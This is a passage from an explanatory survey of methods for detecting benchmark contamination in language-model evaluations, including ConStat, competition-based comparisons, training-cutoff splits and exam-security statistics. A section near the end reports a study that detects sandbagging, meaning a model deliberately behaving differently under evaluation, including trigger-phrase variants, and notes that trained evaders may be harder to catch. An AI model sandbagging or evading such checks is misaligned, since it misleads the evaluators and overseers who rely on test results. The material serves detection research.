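If the new set is 0.29 logits harder for both models, then without a leak the suspect model would have scored about 1.55 logits (1.27 + 0.29) on the old set, or about 82.5%. Memorisation then accounts for about 7.5 of the 12 points it lost, and difficulty for the other 4.5.

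With 500 items in each set, the 95% interval for the memorisation estimate runs from about 2 to 15 points if the four scores are treated as independent. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower because both models answer the same items.

The calculation also assumes that the sets have the same spread of difficulty, so that a line relating new scores to old ones has a slope of 1 on the logit scale. A single clean model can't show whether that is true. The error is small if the clean model is about as strong as the suspect, but large if it is much weaker. A clean model that falls from 40% to 33% has also lost 0.29 logits, yet the estimates of memorisation diverge:

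| True slope | Clean model falls from 80% to 75% | Clean model falls from 40% to 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (new set more spread out) | 6.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 1 | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 1.25 (new set less spread out) | 7.9 points | 13.8 points |

The "clean" model may also have seen the old set. If 3 of its 80 points on that set came from memorisation, the new set is only 0.11 logits harder, and memorisation added about 10 points to the suspect model's old score. If memorisation explains the clean model's whole drop, the sets are equally hard and the leak accounts for all 12 points of the suspect model's drop. An undetected leak in the clean model therefore leads us to overestimate how much harder the new set is and underestimate how much the suspect model gained from memorisation.

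### Finding models that are clean and strong enough

Models from before the old set's release are the safest choice, but they are often too weak, as with the GPT-2 check on GSM1k. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng tried to sort models into clean and exposed by whether they came out before or after each benchmark. In a table of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no clean model. A larger collection of 69 models had a few clean ones, but they were old and much weaker than the others. The sign of the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K depended on how Xiao and Cheng weighted the items. They got a stable estimate only for a benchmark released midway through the models' history, where clean and exposed models overlapped in ability.

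Evaluators can also test whether a newer model has seen the old set. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) introduces an audit that needs only a model's output. The audit flagged 116 of 129 datasets that models had seen in training (90%) and 9 of 179 that they hadn't (5%). If half of the candidate models had seen the old set and the audit worked equally well on it, about one in ten of the models it didn't flag would have seen the set. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that further reinforcement learning tends to hide the evidence of a leak.

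### ConStat, a test based on many models

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use a whole panel of models in place of one clean model. They define contamination by its effect: a model is contaminated if it scores higher on the original benchmark than its performance elsewhere predicts. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a reference benchmark. It can be a reworded version of the original, a set of new items of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same task.
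2. Run the reference models on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues chose 20 from well-known developers and added an imaginary model that guesses at random.
3. Sort the scores on each benchmark separately, pair them by rank, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs. This is a form of equipercentile equating.
4. Use the curve to convert the suspect model's score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original, and subtract that from its actual score.
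5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of both the models and the items (a *bootstrap*), to see whether chance could explain the excess.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which the curve converts to 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points.

The curve improves on subtracting one model's fall because it allows for sets with different spreads. To test the method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained models on half of a benchmark's items, either as published or reworded, and used the other half to measure the true inflation. ConStat detected 98% of the 61 models trained this way when the reference benchmark consisted of new items. The best rival method detected 71%, even though it was given items known to be clean. ConStat's estimates also matched the true inflation closely (r²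 = 0.94). But training directly on test items is a much stronger leak than having a few copies in a large collection of web text.

Among public models, ConStat estimated that Mistral-7b-v0.1's score on GSM8K was inflated by 8 points, Llama-3-70b's on the science benchmark ARC by 8, and Yi-34b's on ARC and HellaSwag by about 6 each. These estimates came from comparisons with new items that GPT-4 Turbo wrote.

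With MathQA as the reference benchmark, ConStat estimated that Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated by 39 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in test format caused this result, rather than contamination. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their MathQA test required an immediate choice between options, which may hurt a small model trained to reason. ConStat's curve corrects for differences in difficulty that affect all models alike, but a difference that affects only some model families looks like contamination.

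The reference models may be contaminated as well. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each one against the rest and removed Mistral-7b-v0.1. They kept Llama-3-70b and Llama-2-Instruct-70b, although they thought both were very likely contaminated on several benchmarks, because keeping them makes the test less likely to flag a clean model. This makes sense for detecting cheating but is wrong for comparing difficulty. If every reference model has gained 5 points from a leak, the curve makes the old set look 5 points easier. ConStat will then find no contamination in a typical model, and an evaluator who uses the curve to compare difficulty will conclude that the new set is harder. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also notes that ConStat needs a defensible reference and provides statistical rather than causal evidence.

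Xiao and Cheng reanalysed the ConStat data, comparing each model's accuracy on original and reworded items. Rewording made the HellaSwag items harder, so even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded versions. After subtracting a clean model's gap, they found an average inflation of 19 points in models trained on the test items and none in two control models trained only on legitimate training questions. This method missed models trained on the reworded items, but a comparison with entirely new items detected them.

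Only 3 of 188 combinations of public model and benchmark showed extra inflation on both comparisons, which suggests that models differ little in how much they gained from leaks. But Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their measure can't detect a leak that raised every model's score equally. For an evaluator with a replacement set, that kind of leak matters most, because the drop in scores it causes on the new set looks the same as the drop from a harder set.

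### Yearly competitions and human results

Mathematics competitions regularly produce new sets of similar problems, and thousands of people take each one without having seen them before. Their results measure each year's difficulty independently of any model's training data.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two competitions, AIME and HMMT. It matched the years by human percentile. If the top 1% of contestants scored 90% in one year and 84% in the next, a model that scored 84% in the second year should have scored 90% in the first. Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 scores predicted, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B by about 40. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, which is less prominent and therefore less likely to be in training data.

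The evidence against QwQ is strong because other models took the same problems and showed a much smaller excess. A general excess of 10 to 20 points is less certain. With 30 problems a year and the usual spread of pass rates (a standard deviation of 0.30), two editions typically differ by almost 8 points by chance, however many models take them. Human percentiles correct only for the part of that difference that affects both people and models. The new editions weren't entirely new either, since Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems online, though they judged that these didn't affect the overall results.

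A larger study casts doubt on using people's scores to measure how hard a test is for models. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on Vietnam's school-leaving exams, which more than a million candidates take each year. Across 18 exams, no model's marks correlated significantly with the candidates' average marks (correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.35). Yet two unrelated models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5, ranked the exams similarly, with a correlation of 0.86. Candidates found Mathematics 2025 the hardest exam, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it.

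Those correlations compare different subjects, such as history and mathematics. Candidates' results may be a better guide to whether one year's mathematics exam was harder than the last. The yearly changes can be very large. A mark of 6 in Economics and Law was higher than the marks of 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether models did worse on the 2026 exams, after adjusting for how much harder or easier candidates had found them. They estimated a drop across the ten subjects, but it was not distinguishable from zero. They rightly don't treat this as proof that the 2025 exams hadn't leaked. The strongest models were also close to full marks, so a leak could have raised their scores only slightly.

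MathArena has since retired its competition benchmarks because of saturation and contamination concerns, and now creates new questions every month from recent research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on editions from before and after a model's release are almost always very consistent. There are exceptions between single editions. From September to October 2026, four of the five listed models fell by between 1 and 7 points on the final-answer questions, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by 18.5. The September questions were probably too recent to be in its training data. With only about 50 questions in each edition, one model can fall much further than the others without any leak.

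### Items from before and after a training cutoff

When every item has a date, an evaluator can compare a model's accuracy on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of programming contests, found no notable change around any model's cutoff and took this as a sign that contamination had little effect.

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether models do worse after their cutoffs depends heavily on how the questions are made. The team used o4-mini to turn theorems from research papers into 1,643 questions that take several steps to solve. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs. But on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of an earlier benchmark's papers, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after their cutoffs. With abstracts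 from the team's own set of papers, the drop was only 0.7 to 2.3 points.

A model may therefore have seen the source material even if its score doesn't fall. To investigate why, *Test of Time* took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo2, an open model, and estimated which training documents most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the multi-step ones.

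Difficulty may also change over time. The team suggests that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make later questions easier and hide the effect of a leak.

Comparing two models with different training cutoffs can help separate leakage from difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's cutoff is October 2023, and its successor R1-0528's is July 2024. Only R1-0528 can have been trained on items published between those dates, and neither model can have been trained on later ones. If R1-0528's lead in logits is larger on items from between the cutoffs than on later items, memorisation is a likely reason. A general change in difficulty would affect both models, so it mostly cancels out. This assumes that R1-0528 hasn't improved more on the kinds of items that were common between the cutoffs.

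### What exam security adds

Exam boards face the same problem when early candidates pass questions on to later ones, so they limit how often each item appears. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes the Sympson–Hetter method, which can, for example, keep any item from reaching more than 20% of test takers. An AI evaluator could give each outside model only part of a secret set, so that a single leak exposes fewer items.

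Boards can also watch for items that become easier. Suppose an item had a difficulty of 1 when it was new, so 27% of models with an ability of 0 solved it. If 54% of newer models with that ability solve it, its difficulty has apparently fallen by about 1.2 logits, and it may have leaked. This works when only a few items leak at a time. A public benchmark usually leaks all at once, which makes the models look more able rather than making the items look easier, so the evaluator has to estimate ability from the new set.

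Methods for detecting cheats make the same comparison between secure and exposed items. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes an index by McLeod that updates the probability of cheating after every answer. On a 28-item test with 15 leaked items, it caught 80% of cheats and wrongly flagged 3% of honest candidates. The gated item response model estimates a "true ability" and a "cheating ability" and checks whether the second is higher. These methods work best when the exam board knows the items' difficulties from before the leak. For an AI benchmark, stored answers from models tested when the old set was new could supply those difficulties, but clean models are still needed to put the new items on the same scale.

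*Person-fit* statistics look for unlikely patterns within a single test taker's answers. The best known, l_z, uses the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern:

l_z = (observed log-probability − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

Suppose a model of ability 0 attempts four items, two with a difficulty of −2 and two with +2. If it solves only the two easy items, l_z is +0.7. If it solves only the two hard ones, its score and estimated ability are the same, but l_z is −5.4. A model that had memorised a few hard answers could produce this second pattern.

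Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item curves to the answers of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe or truthful response as correct. On 196 items from one of these benchmarks, HarmBench, they used l_z to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently when it is being tested. To imitate it, they told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to all the items, to the model's weakest category of harm, or only to items containing a trigger phrase. They set the threshold for l_z so that it would flag 10% of normal models, and then compared each model's ability on 40 items with its earlier ability:

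| Where the model changed its behaviour | Flagged by l_z | Flagged by either check |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest category or trigger phrase | 90% to 97% | 94% to 97% |
| All items | 35% | 94% to 97% |

When a model becomes more cautious on every item, its answers look like those of a normal model with a different ability. For the same reason, l_z would miss a benchmark leak that helps about equally on every item. Comparing the model's ability with an estimate from before the leak could still detect it, but a new model has no such estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models that were told to be cautious, not models that had memorised answers, and they warn that models trained to evade detection may be harder to catch.

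They also found that three abilities, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlated negatively with scores on two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful ones. If a new safety set contained more of these harmless requests than the old one, strict models would lose points and permissive ones would gain. An evaluator could easily mistake the strict models' losses for a sign that the old set had leaked.

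A change in the clean model can cause a similar mistake. If an evaluator tested it on the old set last year and on the new set today, its provider may have altered it in between without changing its name. The evaluator can check for this by rerunning some of the old items alongside the new set and comparing the answers with the stored ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models by comparing their pattern of answers to 500 items with stored answers.
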